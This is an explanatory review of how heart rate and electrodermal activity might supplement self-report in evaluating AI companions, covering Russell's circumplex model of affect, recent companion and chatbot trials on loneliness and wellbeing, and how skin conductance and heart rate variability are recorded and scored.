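# Heart Rate and Electrodermal Activity as Evidence of User Affect in Evaluations of AI Companions

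## What are valence, arousal and wellbeing?

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that people design or adopt for friendship, romance or emotional support. Evaluators mostly ask users how they feel. This is a form of self-report, which is any measure made up of a person's own answers, from one rating to a long questionnaire. Heart rate and electrodermal activity (changes in the skin's electrical properties caused by the sweat glands) often shift when a person becomes excited, frightened or upset, but also for reasons that have little to do with feeling, such as climbing stairs. Researchers can record both signals during a conversation without asking the user anything, so these signals might provide an independent check on the user's answers.

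Suppose a user spends twenty minutes telling an AI companion about a breakup and afterwards rates the chat as comforting. A wristband shows that the user's pulse was faster during the chat than at rest. Perhaps the conversation upset the user, who then gave a kind rating. The user may instead have been upset about the breakup but comforted by the companion, in which case the rating and the pulse are both accurate. Or the user may have been pacing the room. Whether the faster pulse can count for or against the rating depends on what each of them measures, and everyday words such as "feeling" and "emotion" are too vague to settle that.

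### Affect, emotion, mood and wellbeing

Affect is how a person feels at a given moment. Psychologists commonly describe it by valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm the person feels. This felt arousal is distinct from physiological arousal, which is the activation of the body. A fast pulse is a sign of physiological arousal, but it does not by itself show that the person feels activated.

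An emotion includes more than affect, and it is usually about something. A user may be angry at a former partner, for example, or ashamed of a message sent late at night. James Russell's *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (2003) calls the target of such a state its Object and describes a typical emotional episode. An event changes the person's affect. The person attributes the change to the event, weighs what the event means for their goals, and acts. Their face and body also change, and at some point they notice that they are angry or ashamed. The paper defines mood as prolonged affect with no definite Object, but sets no minimum length. A user who has felt flat for days, whatever they were doing, is in a low mood.

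Wellbeing is how a person's life is going for them over weeks or longer, and it includes mood, satisfaction and loneliness. In its guidelines on measuring subjective wellbeing, the OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, distinguishes life evaluation (such as satisfaction with life), affect, and eudaimonia (a sense of worth, meaning and purpose). Affect is part of wellbeing, but the affect of one evening is a very small part. The user in the example could enjoy every chat and still, over two months, see less of friends and grow less satisfied with life. A painful conversation might also improve the user's wellbeing by prompting a call to a sister. An evaluator who measures only the twenty minutes of chat cannot detect either outcome, even with accurate measurements.

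### Russell's circumplex model

Wilhelm Wundt was already sorting feelings by pleasantness and excitement in the 1890s. In the 1970s, most psychologists divided feelings into six to twelve independent scales, such as sadness, anxiety, anger and elation. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, proposed the version now in common use, which places feelings around a circle, with similar ones side by side and opposite ones across from each other. Variables that fall into this kind of circular order form a circumplex. Russell recalled in Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016) that the idea began as chalkboard drawings he made from intuition alone as an undergraduate research assistant.

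To test it, Russell chose 28 words for feelings, from *happy* and *astonished* to *droopy* and *serene*, and gave them to 36 students at the University of British Columbia. Each student sorted the words into eight categories: pleasure, excitement, arousal, distress, misery, depression, sleepiness and contentment. Each then arranged the categories around a circle so that opposites faced each other. Ten students produced exactly the predicted order, and the median correlation between a student's arrangement and the prediction was 0.80.

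The sorting also gave every word an angle. Russell spaced the eight categories evenly, with pleasure at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, misery at 180° and sleepiness at 270°. A word's position is the average direction of the categories that students chose for it. For *excited*, 29 students chose excitement, 5 chose arousal and 2 chose pleasure. Treat each choice as an arrow of length one that points at the category's angle, and add the arrows:

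- horizontal: 2 × cos 0° + 29 × cos 45° + 5 × cos 90° ≈ 22.5
- vertical: 2 × sin 0° + 29 × sin 45° + 5 × sin 90° ≈ 25.5

The sum points at 48.6°, slightly past excitement toward arousal. Its length divided by 36 is about 0.95. A value of 1 would mean that every student chose the same category. The value ranged from 0.71 to 0.97 across the 28 words, so the students largely agreed.

Because a task with eight categories on a circle is likely to produce a circle, Russell also tried methods that did not assume one. Another 34 students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, grouped the words by similarity without being given any categories. Multidimensional scaling, a statistical procedure, turned the groupings into a map that places words close together if people often grouped them together. Two dimensions were enough, since adding a second cut the map's misfit from 0.288 to 0.073 and adding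 a third lowered it only to 0.053. Direct ratings of each word for pleasure and arousal produced much the same map, and each of the three maps accounted for 94 or 95 percent of the variance in the others.

These results concern what people take the words to mean. In a last study, 343 students instead rated how accurately 518 adjectives described the way they had felt that day. Their answers on the 28 words (with near-synonyms for two of them) formed the same rough circle, but its two dimensions accounted for only 45.8 percent of the variance. Measurement error and differences in how people use rating scales explain some of the shortfall.

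The table below gives illustrative coordinates for five states on the circle. The coordinates run from −1 to 1 and assume a feeling at full strength; a mild feeling would lie nearer the centre, which stands for neutral.

| State | Angle | Valence | Arousal | Where the angle comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 48.6° | 0.66 | 0.75 | The word *excited* in the 1980 sorting |
| Distress | 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 | The category of distress in the 1980 sorting |
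| Sadness | 207.5° | −0.89 | −0.46 | The word *sad* in the 1980 sorting |
| Boredom | about 240° | −0.50 | −0.87 | The plotted position of *bored*, between *depressed* and *droopy* |
| Relief | about 320° | 0.77 | −0.64 | Absent from the 28 words; placed by analogy with *calm* (316.2°) and *serene* (328.6°) |

Such numbers are imprecise. When students reported on their own day, *sad*, *gloomy* and *depressed* moved towards the horizontal axis, which means that sadness was closer to neutral in arousal when people felt it than when they defined it. The position of relief is also debatable, since someone who has just escaped a bad outcome may still be shaking.

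### Core affect

By 2003 Russell was using the two dimensions to describe only core affect, the simple feeling of being well or badly off and energised or worn out. Core affect is one ingredient of an emotion. A person's core affect is a single point that moves around the map during the day. Russell compares it to felt body temperature, which people can notice without having a word for it or knowing what is making them hot.

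People often do not know why they feel as they do. Core affect responds to hormones, illness, noise, the weather, coffee and a week's accumulated stress. People cannot observe these causes directly, so they infer one, usually quickly and sometimes wrongly. A user who feels better after twenty minutes with a companion may credit the companion when a meal caused the improvement. A rating of "comforting" therefore combines a feeling with a less reliable judgement about its cause.

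In the theory of core affect, felt arousal is also distinct from the state of the body. Russell treats valence and arousal as states of the central nervous system that people experience as feelings and that have correlates elsewhere in the body. Drawing on work by the psychologist Robert Thayer, Russell notes that self-reported arousal is only weakly related to any single bodily measure, and more strongly to several combined.

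### Are pleasant and unpleasant feelings opposites?

On the circle, more pleasure means less displeasure. A rival view treats pleasant and unpleasant feeling as separate quantities, so a person could feel a lot or a little of both. Many readers attributed this view to the psychologists David Watson and Auke Tellegen, because their influential 1985 model described mood by two independent dimensions, Positive Affect and Negative Affect.

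Much of the argument was about labels. Watson and Tellegen's Positive Affect covered only pleasant states with high activation, such as enthusiasm, and their Negative Affect only unpleasant states with high activation, such as nervousness. Russell and Carroll (1999) point out in *The Phoenix of Bipolarity* that, with these definitions, the independence of the two follows from arithmetic. Let *x* be valence and *y* arousal, uncorrelated and on scales with the same spread. Positive Affect is then *y* + *x* and Negative Affect is *y* − *x*. Their covariance is the variance of *y* minus the variance of *x*, which is zero. Pleasant and unpleasant can still be opposites, and Watson and Tellegen agreed that in self-ratings they are.

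Low correlations had also misled people. According to Russell and Carroll, two perfectly opposite feelings should correlate at −1 with one response format but at only −0.467 with another, and measurement error would weaken the correlation further.

A scale for Positive Affect in Watson and Tellegen's sense leaves out comfort, calm and relief, which are pleasant but low in arousal. An evaluator who used such a scale could wrongly conclude that a soothing companion had not made its users feel better.

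Some disagreement remains. *The Two General Activation Systems of Affect* (1999), which Watson and Tellegen wrote with two colleagues, concludes that the circle does not fit the data closely, because its dimensions are not entirely independent and only the one from pleasant to unpleasant is completely bipolar. John Cacioppo and his collaborators go further. In their evaluative space model, positive and negative valence are separate and potentially independent. Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues review this model and its competitors in *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience* (2013).

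This matters for the breakup example because someone who talks through a loss may well feel comforted and sad at the same time, and a single point can record only the balance between the two feelings. For most people, ratings of *happy* usually fall as ratings of *sad* rise, but mixed feelings can still occur, and they are probably more common than usual when people talk to a companion.

### How valence and arousal go together in one person

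Some theorists have assumed that arousal is the intensity of valence, so that stronger feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant, always involve more arousal. A graph of arousal against valence would then form a V with its lowest point at neutral. Others have assumed a straight-line relation or none. Kuppens and colleagues compared six such proposals using eight datasets in which people reported their reactions to photographs and paintings, emotions they remembered, or feelings during daily life.

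Seven of the eight data sets favoured some form of V-shaped relation between valence and arousal, usually a lopsided one, but the pattern was weak. Valence accounted for 34 percent of the variance in arousal in the published norms for 956 emotional photographs. In daily life, the average pattern accounted for about 1 percent. The daily-life figure comes from two studies in which students answered prompts at random moments. One followed 80 students in Europe for a week, with an average of 59 reports each, and the other followed 349 in the United States for about a month, with an average of 201. The relation also varied a great deal between people, some of whom felt more activated the better they felt, while others felt calmer. Kuppens and colleagues concluded that it can take almost any form in a given person.

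An evaluator with a bodily signal of arousal wants to infer valence from arousal, which worked even less well than inferring arousal from valence. Arousal accounted for 10 percent of the variance in valence for the photographs and 1 percent or less in daily life.

The relationship between valence and arousal also varies across countries. In *On the Relationship Between Valence and Arousal in Samples Across the Globe* (2022), 8,590 people in 33 societies described how they had felt at a remembered moment. In the pooled sample, arousal rose with pleasant feeling but not with unpleasant feeling, which fits neither independence nor a symmetrical V. Valence accounted for 5 percent of the variance in arousal in Finland and 43 percent in Beijing. A rule that converts one into the other for one group of users may well fail for another.

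### What the two coordinates leave out

Fear, anger, jealousy and guilt are all unpleasant and activated, and Russell accepts that they might occur with identical core affect. They differ in how the person interprets the situation. Pride, for example, consists of feeling good and thinking that the good feeling is about oneself.

Much of what users feel with a companion involves a belief or comparison as well as valence and arousal. Feeling understood is pleasant, but it also includes a belief that the other party has grasped what one meant. Two users could have the same valence and arousal when one feels understood and the other merely enjoys flattery. Loneliness involves a comparison between the relationships a person has and the ones they want. It can come with agitation or listlessness, so it doesn't correspond to a single combination of valence and arousal.

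Attachment and dependence are even harder to describe in terms of valence and arousal because they are not momentary states. Attachment is a lasting bond with a particular person or companion, and it may become visible only when the company changes or withdraws the companion. Dependence is a pattern of needing the companion to cope. A dependent user may feel calm and content in every conversation and struggle only when the service is down.

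Russell deliberately set such matters aside in the 1980 paper. Earlier analyses had found extra dimensions, including dominance and social orientation, which he interpreted as beliefs about the causes and consequences of a feeling, separate from the feeling itself. This is a sensible way to define affect, but it means that even perfect data on valence and arousal would leave most of the relationship between user and companion undescribed.

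*Read My Face* (Höfling, Gerdes and colleagues, 2020) found that skin conductance was specifically associated with self-reported arousal while volunteers looked at emotional pictures. But even if skin conductance, or the faster pulse in the example, tracked felt arousal without error, it would give the user's height on the map but not the horizontal position, which represents valence. In the table, excitement and distress have almost the same arousal (0.75 and 0.71) but very different valences (0.66 and −0.71), so the evaluator has to get valence from another source.

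## How are AI companions evaluated now, and what can self-report miss?

Most evaluations of AI companions rely on self-report. Researchers ask users to rate a feeling after a chat, or to fill in questionnaires about loneliness, stress or mood at the start and end of a trial. The table shows five common formats.

| Instrument | What the user does | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Assessment Manikin | Picks one cartoon figure from each of three rows: frowning to smiling for valence, drowsy to wide-eyed for arousal, small to large for feeling in control | This moment |
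| Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) | Rates 20 words, such as *enthusiastic* and *nervous*, from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely) | Chosen by the researcher, from this moment to the past year |
| UCLA loneliness scale, three-item version | Reports how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated: hardly ever or never (1), some of the time (2) or often (3) | Life in general |
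| Perceived Stress Scale | Reports how often they felt, for example, unable to control important things, from 0 (never) to 4 (very often) | The past month |
| Momentary assessment | Answers a phone prompt several times a day, for example by rating how pleasant they feel from 0 to 100 | This moment, many times over |

In *Pre-Analysis Plan*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) chose the three-item loneliness scale for a large French experiment. Total scores range from 3 to 9. Other versions of the scale have more items.

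These instruments measure different things. The Manikin locates a feeling on Russell's map of valence and arousal. PANAS uses Watson and Tellegen's definition of Positive Affect, so it can miss a soothing effect. The Perceived Stress Scale measures how uncontrollable and overloaded a person feels their life is, which one good conversation is unlikely to change. A user can therefore pick the Manikin's smiling figure after every chat and have a worse loneliness score at the end of the month, and both results can be accurate.

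### What the main trials found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the main report of a four-week experiment with ChatGPT run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the experiment alongside a study of ordinary ChatGPT use. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished, so the results describe the minority who stayed. Participants used the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and also to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. Participants rated their valence and arousal after each daily session, but the main outcomes were questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence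 and problematic use of the chatbot.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month and socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the experiment cannot show that the chatbot caused either change. In a revised version from October 2025, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but lonely people may use a chatbot more. Phang and colleagues had earlier reported better outcomes with voice than with text after adjusting for time spent. Participants chose that time themselves after random assignment, so adjusting for it can reintroduce bias that randomising prevents.

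In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, wrote a one-sentence journal entry, or chatted daily with Sam, a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend. Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among students with a human partner and by about 2 percent in each of the other two groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). However, UBC's news release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students felt less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling.

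A much larger experiment also found that pleasant chats did not make people less lonely. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget and colleagues asked half of a sample of French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), the study had 12,365 participants, and the chatbot group rated their conversations as more pleasant on average than the control group did. Yet the chatbot group also reported more loneliness, lower life satisfaction, more depressed feeling and more dinners alone. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically significant harm could still be small.

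Other trials have found benefits or no difference. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), participants rated their loneliness from 1 to 100 every day for a week. Users of a companion built for the study reported an average drop of 16 percentage points, according to an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), using a companion chatbot for three weeks did not significantly change loneliness or social health compared with playing word games for the same period. The trials differ in their chatbots, participants, comparison groups and scales, so their results do not directly contradict one another.

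In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Stanford researchers Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who already used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, containing 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). People who used chatbots for companionship reported lower wellbeing, whether the researchers identified companionship from users' stated main purpose, their descriptions of the relationship or their chats. A survey at one point in time cannot show whether companionship lowers wellbeing or unhappy people seek it out.

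The next table separates what users told the researchers from what the researchers took from records.

| Study | From users' answers | From logs or text |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues; Phang and colleagues | Loneliness, contact with others, dependence, problematic use, daily valence and arousal | Estimated time spent; emotional cues in 31,857 conversations |
| Li and colleagues | Loneliness, daily mood | Empathy expressed in the messages |
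| Fréget and colleagues | Loneliness, life satisfaction, happiness, depressed feeling, meals alone, days of chatting | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wellbeing, main use, description of the relationship, intensity of use, self-disclosure | Topics of 4,664 donated chat sessions |

Fréget and colleagues use the number of meals eaten alone and meetings with friends to measure "objective loneliness", but participants counted these meals and meetings themselves. Every finding on feeling or wellbeing in these four studies therefore depends on users' answers.

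Trials of chatbots for stress also rely on self-report. *Effects of AI Conversational Agents on Stress Reduction* (Von Ahlefeldt, Margondai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 controlled trials published between 2015 and 2025. At least 14 used some version of the Perceived Stress Scale, and none used heart rate variability, the variation in the time between successive heartbeats, as a primary outcome. About half of the trials found that stress fell more with a chatbot than in the comparison group. The review is described as a meta-analysis in its title but contains no pooled estimate, and its abstract and introduction are inconsistent about whether any trial recorded physiology. Other chatbot studies have recorded bodily signals.

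### How users' answers can mislead

Self-report is weak partly because it relies on memory. To answer the Perceived Stress Scale, a user has to summarise a month in a few numbers, and a bad morning may affect the answers. In the French experiment, participants reported at the end of the 28 days how many days they had chatted, and the researchers could not check because they had no access to the conversations. This error does not affect their main comparison, which was between everyone assigned to chat and everyone in the control group, regardless of what each person remembered doing. They also asked about happiness "yesterday", which is easier to remember but makes the answer depend heavily on one day.

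People may also give the answers they think the researcher wants. Participants in a chatbot trial know they are using a chatbot and can often guess what result the researchers hope for. Von Ahlefeldt and colleagues note that the chatbot and control groups improved by similar amounts in some trials, and they suggest expectation as one explanation. Other possible explanations are that participants paid closer attention to their own stress or that the control activities really helped. A wish to please the researchers is a poor explanation of the French results, because the people told to chat reported feeling worse. It could explain those results only if participants had guessed that the researchers expected harm.

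Embarrassment can also distort self-reports. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), respondents reported much less sexual roleplay with chatbots than other researchers had found in chat data. Some respondents may have concealed it, but part of the gap probably comes from comparing different groups of users, because respondents also reported less software development, which few people have a reason to hide.

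Loyalty to the companion can also distort users' ratings, even in an anonymous questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which users of Replika, a companion app, described the chatbot as a sentient partner with emotional needs and felt an obligation to it. A user who feels this way may find it disloyal to rate a conversation as upsetting. Some may also worry that bad ratings will lead the company to change the companion.

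Public reviews have a related problem, because the people who write them are not typical users. The To Vima article reports that companion apps whose reviews mentioned loneliness more often received higher star ratings. It concludes that people who used the apps to reduce loneliness benefited more from them. This is weak evidence, because disappointed users may have left without writing a review, and devoted users may be the most willing to write about being lonely.

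Users may also lack insight into what they are doing. When Zhang and colleagues asked users in the Stanford study for their one main reason for using chatbots, only 11.8 percent chose companionship. Yet 51.0 percent used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship freely, and 92.9 percent of those who donated chats had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. An evaluator who relied on the multiple-choice question would have missed most of the companionship.

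However, these figures do not show that most users misunderstood themselves. A person can use Character.AI mainly for entertainment and still think of one character as a friend. One conversation was enough to count a user in the 92.9 percent, and Zhang and colleagues note that such conversations can be part of a story the user is acting out. The people who donated chats may also differ from those who did not. The gap between 11.8 and 51.0 percent is more useful because both numbers come from the same people. Both are self-reports, so a better question would have captured much of what the first question missed.

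Russell's account of core affect suggests that people are better at reporting a feeling than at identifying what caused it. A participant in the French experiment could know that a chat was pleasant and that the month had been lonely, without knowing whether the month would have been less lonely without the chats. Only a comparison with the control group can show that. If the evaluator has a comparison group, "How lonely have you felt?" is therefore a safer question than "Has your companion made you less lonely?"

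Users may also come to interpret the scale differently. Suppose a user answers "some of the time" to all three loneliness items, for a score of 6. After a month of daily conversations about personal matters, the user notices lonely evenings that they used to overlook. They now answer "often" to all three items and score 9, although their evenings haven't changed. A control group does not remove this error, because only the people who chatted have changed how they use the scale. The error could explain part of the rise in loneliness in the French experiment, but it fits less well with the additional dinners alone, because counting dinners depends little on a person's standard for loneliness. A user accustomed to a companion that answers at any hour may also come to expect more attention from friends, and so feel left out more easily.

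Finally, asking users how they feel can disturb what the evaluator wants to measure. A rating scale that appears every two minutes would interrupt a conversation about a breakup and keep drawing the user's attention back to their own feelings. The MIT and OpenAI team avoided this by asking after the session, but one pair of ratings then has to represent the whole conversation. A user who was distressed for ten minutes and relieved for the last five may report only the relief. In *The Emerging Roles of AI in Self-Directed Stress Management*, a review of 35 studies, Reyes, Teo and Hartanto (2026) describe self-reports as brief snapshots of experience and argue that wearable sensors could fill the gaps. However, sensors record the state of the body, so an evaluator still has to work out how the user felt.

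### Why self-report remains the main evidence

Despite these problems, a person's report is the most direct evidence of how that person feels. Affect is subjective, so no bodily measurement can show its true value. Researchers learned that skin conductance is related to felt arousal by comparing it with volunteers' reports, as Höfling and colleagues did. If a user reports feeling calm but the signal suggests otherwise, the evaluator cannot simply assume the signal is right, particularly since bodily signals and reports generally agree only weakly.

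This argument is strongest for feelings at the moment of asking, weaker for last month's stress, and weakest for a companion's effect on a person's life. It also depends on the user being willing to answer honestly. A user can know that a chat was upsetting and still give it five stars. Evaluators can reduce some of the faults without sensors by asking sooner, withholding the answers from the company that runs the companion, offering more than one description of the relationship, and including counts of specific events alongside ratings.

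Logs provide another check, and they are often easier to obtain than bodily signals. They show how long someone chatted, at what hour and about what, without relying on the user's memory. Phang and colleagues compared logs with self-report for about 400 ChatGPT users who had answered a survey. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations in which automated classifiers detected affection or requests for support. This agreement supports both sources, at least for groups of users. The classifiers can misread individual conversations, and some classify the chatbot's own words, so a more affectionate chatbot could raise the count without any change in the user.

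Even an accurate log records only behaviour, and the same behaviour can accompany very different feelings. Two hours of chatting a night may mean that a user enjoys the companion or cannot cope without it. The text of the messages can also mislead. In the student trial, the chatbot Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so an evaluator who read only the messages would have ranked Sam first, but the students' loneliness scores favoured the human partners. One possible explanation is that students were more likely to return empathy to a person than to Sam.

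Logs also contain only what the user types or says. Someone who writes "I'm fine, go on" may be crying, and a long pause may mean that the user is upset or has just stepped away. Heart rate and skin conductance can still be recorded during the pause.

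## How are electrodermal activity and heart rate produced, recorded and scored?

A message that upsets or excites a user can change their sweating and heart rate within seconds, even if they type nothing. These changes are produced by the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, sweat glands and other organs. Its sympathetic branch, which activates the body, acts on both the sweat glands and the heart. Its parasympathetic branch slows the heart but does not control the sweat glands. Skin conductance and heart rate can therefore move in different directions even when both sensors are working properly.

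### Electrodermal activity

Electrodermal activity (EDA) starts when bursts of impulses in the skin's sympathetic nerves cause sweat glands to push salty fluid up their ducts towards the surface. This fluid conducts electricity better than dry skin, so the skin's conductance rises, often before any sweat is visible.

To measure conductance, researchers attach two electrodes, apply a small constant voltage and record the current between them. In *Reliability of Physiological Responses Induced by Basic Emotions*, Jang, Byun and colleagues (2019) applied 0.5 volts across two fingers of the non-dominant hand. Conductance is current divided by voltage, so a current of 2 microamperes would mean a conductance of 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 microsiemens (µS). Their participants averaged slightly more than 4 µS at rest.

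Researchers divide the signal into two parts. The skin conductance level is the slowly changing part, which drifts over minutes. A skin conductance response is a brief rise that begins a second or more after an event or occurs with no visible cause. Suppose a user's conductance is steady at 4.00 µS when an unkind message appears. The conductance starts to rise 1.8 seconds later, reaches 4.12 µS and then falls back over several seconds. This response has a latency of 1.8 seconds and an amplitude of 0.12 µS.

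Very small rises may be noise, so researchers set a minimum amplitude. They also link a response to an event only if it begins within a set time after the event. Laboratories use different values for both. *Affective polarization of space under imminent physical threat* (Kastendieck, Hess and Blaison, 2026), an experiment on the threat of electric shock, required a rise of at least 0.01 µS that began 1 to 3 seconds after the event. *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training*, a study of learned fear, required at least 0.04 µS and allowed 0.9 to 4 seconds. A rise of 0.03 µS after two seconds would count under the first rule but not the second, so an evaluator should fix the rule before looking at the data.

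Chats rarely contain a single, clearly timed event. A user may take twenty seconds to read a long reply, and the evaluator cannot know which sentence caused a skin conductance response. Counting these responses per minute avoids this problem, but people also have responses with no visible cause, so the count means little without a comparison period.

The average skin conductance response depends on whether researchers include events that produce no response. If three messages produce responses of 0.20, 0 and 0.10 µS, the mean amplitude of the two nonzero responses is 0.15 µS. Including the zero gives a mean of 0.10 µS, which researchers call the magnitude. *The effect of being watched on facial EMG and autonomic activity* reports magnitude, which reflects both how often and how strongly people responded.

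Responses often overlap because conductance takes longer to fall than to rise. For example, a first response might peak at 0.30 µS above the starting level and fall to 0.20 µS before a second begins and raises the signal to 0.35 µS. Measured from its lowest point to its peak, the second response is 0.15 µS. But without it the signal would have kept falling, perhaps to 0.10 µS by the time of the second peak, in which case the second response added 0.25 µS.

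Kastendieck and colleagues dealt with overlapping responses by hand. Many other researchers use deconvolution, in which software models every burst of nerve activity as producing a response of the same general shape, with a steep rise and a slow fall. The software treats the recording as a drifting level plus copies of this shape, and estimates the timing and size of the bursts that best reproduce the recording. *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement* (Peeters, Dirks and colleagues, 2026) used a deconvolution method called cvxEDA. The results of cvxEDA depend on the assumed shape, which fits some people better than others.

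EDA measures are related but not interchangeable. Naranowicz, Jankowiak and Behnke (2022), in *Native and non-native language contexts differently modulate mood-driven electrodermal activity*, compared how much each measure differed between a pleasant and an unpleasant film condition. The difference in conductance level correlated at 0.62 with the difference in the number of responses, but at only 0.31 with the difference in amplitude. An evaluator who tries all three measures and reports the one that changed is likely to find an effect by chance.

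Some people produce few skin conductance responses or none. *Fear expression is suppressed by tyrosine administration* excluded 8 of its 56 volunteers from the main analysis because their responses to a warning signal never reached 0.01 µS. A flat recording is therefore weak evidence that a user stayed calm. Before the chat begins, an evaluator can check whether a deep breath or a sudden noise produces a response. Excluding people who don't respond is reasonable, but the results then apply only to the remaining users.

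### Heart rate

The heart's pacemaker, a small region called the sinoatrial node, would keep the heart beating without any input from nerves. *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* (Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Society for Psychophysiological Research, gives the rate without that input as about 70 to 120 beats per minute. Healthy young and middle-aged adults average only about 65 to 70 at rest, mainly because the parasympathetic branch slows the pacemaker.

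The parasympathetic branch slows the heart through the vagus nerve, which releases acetylcholine. This effect appears within the same beat or the next one. Sympathetic nerves speed up the heart by releasing norepinephrine, but their effect begins after about 1.7 seconds and builds more gradually.

Quigley and colleagues often prefer heart period, the time between successive beats in milliseconds (ms), to heart rate because it changes more nearly in proportion to nerve activity. Heart rate in beats per minute is 60,000 divided by the heart period. In their example, a typical 40-year-old's heart period would be 600 ms without any influence from the nerves. Sympathetic activity shortens it by 35 ms and parasympathetic activity lengthens it by 280 ms, which gives 845 ms, or 71 beats per minute.

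Suppose this person's pulse rises to 80 beats per minute (a heart period of 750 ms) during a chat. The table shows three ways this could happen. The first row is the example from Quigley and colleagues, and the other rows use invented numbers.

| State | Without nerves | Sympathetic effect | Parasympathetic effect | Heart period | Beats per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 600 ms | −35 ms | +280 ms | 845 ms | 71 |
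| More sympathetic activity | 600 ms | −130 ms | +280 ms | 750 ms | 80 |
| Less parasympathetic activity | 600 ms | −35 ms | +185 ms | 750 ms | 80 |
| More of both | 600 ms | −180 ms | +330 ms | 750 ms | 80 |

Heart rate alone cannot distinguish the last three rows. A simultaneous rise in skin conductance would make sympathetic activation more likely but would not prove it, because the sympathetic nerves to the skin and those to the heart do not always act together.

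The two branches often work in opposition. Weissman and Mendes (2021), in *Correlation of sympathetic and parasympathetic nervous system activity*, combined four studies in which 325 people gave a speech to evaluators and then did mental arithmetic or answered questions. They estimated sympathetic activity from the delay between the heart's electrical signal and the opening of the aortic valve, and parasympathetic activity from the variation in heart rate that follows breathing. On average, sympathetic activity rose and parasympathetic activity fell during the tasks. During recovery, however, parasympathetic activity rose above its resting level while sympathetic activity was still raised. A user's pulse could therefore look normal just after a painful conversation, before the body has returned to rest.

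### Heart rate variability and RMSSD

The time between heartbeats varies even at rest. The heart speeds up slightly as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out. One common measure of this heart rate variability (HRV) is RMSSD, the square root of the mean squared difference between successive intervals.

Take four intervals of 800, 820, 790 and 810 ms:

- The mean interval is 3,220 ÷ 4 = 805 ms, so heart rate is 60,000 ÷ 805 ≈ 74.5 beats per minute.
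- The differences between successive intervals are +20, −30 and +20 ms.
- The squared differences are 400, 900 and 400, with a mean of about 566.7.
- The square root of 566.7 is about 23.8, so RMSSD is 23.8 ms.

A higher RMSSD usually indicates a stronger parasympathetic influence, because sympathetic effects on the heart are too slow to change with each breath. Drugs that block the vagus nerve's effect on the heart eliminate RMSSD. However, the rate and depth of breathing also affect HRV, and speech disrupts its rhythm. Quigley and colleagues therefore advise against comparing periods of speaking with silent ones. For a voice companion, a few minutes of talking about a neutral topic would be a better baseline than silence.

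Some software also reports the ratio of slow to fast variation in the heartbeat as a "balance" between the sympathetic and parasympathetic branches. Quigley and colleagues reject this use because both branches affect the slow variation.

Four intervals last about three seconds, which is far too short for a reliable estimate. Quigley and colleagues recommend at least 30 seconds to a minute for variation linked to breathing and about two minutes for slower variation. RMSSD from pieces as short as ten seconds can come close to that of a longer recording, but only when averaged over many of them. An evaluator therefore needs minutes of clean data and cannot give a meaningful RMSSD for a single message.

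The data must be clean because RMSSD is very sensitive to missed beats. If the sensor misses the beat between the second and third intervals in the example, the record becomes 800, 1,610 and 810 ms. Heart rate then appears to drop from 74.5 to 55.9 beats per minute, and RMSSD jumps from 23.8 to about 805 ms. A longer recording would reduce the error, but Quigley and colleagues report that a single missed beat in two minutes can still increase HRV several-fold.

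### Electrocardiogram and optical pulse sensors

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes, usually on the chest or limbs. Each beat produces a sharp spike, which a system taking 1,000 samples a second can locate to within 1 ms. Most watches and wristbands instead use photoplethysmography (PPG). They shine light into the skin and measure how much returns, which changes with each pulse of blood.

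The pulse wave has a rounded peak, which makes it harder to time exactly. The wave's travel time from the heart to the wrist also varies with the state of the blood vessels. Quigley and colleagues conclude that optical sensors measure the heart period acceptably or well at rest and less accurately during physical activity. Optical and ECG measurements of HRV agree only modestly. Many wearables use green light, which is affected by skin colour more than infrared light is, so accuracy may differ between groups of users.

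Research devices do not always perform better than consumer ones. *Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements* (Brandebusemeyer, Georgi and Arnrich, 2026) describes a test in which Sinichi and colleagues compared four optical devices with ECG in 40 people. The EmbracePlus, a research wristband made by Empatica, did no better than the three consumer devices, and agreement with ECG was limited, especially when people moved.

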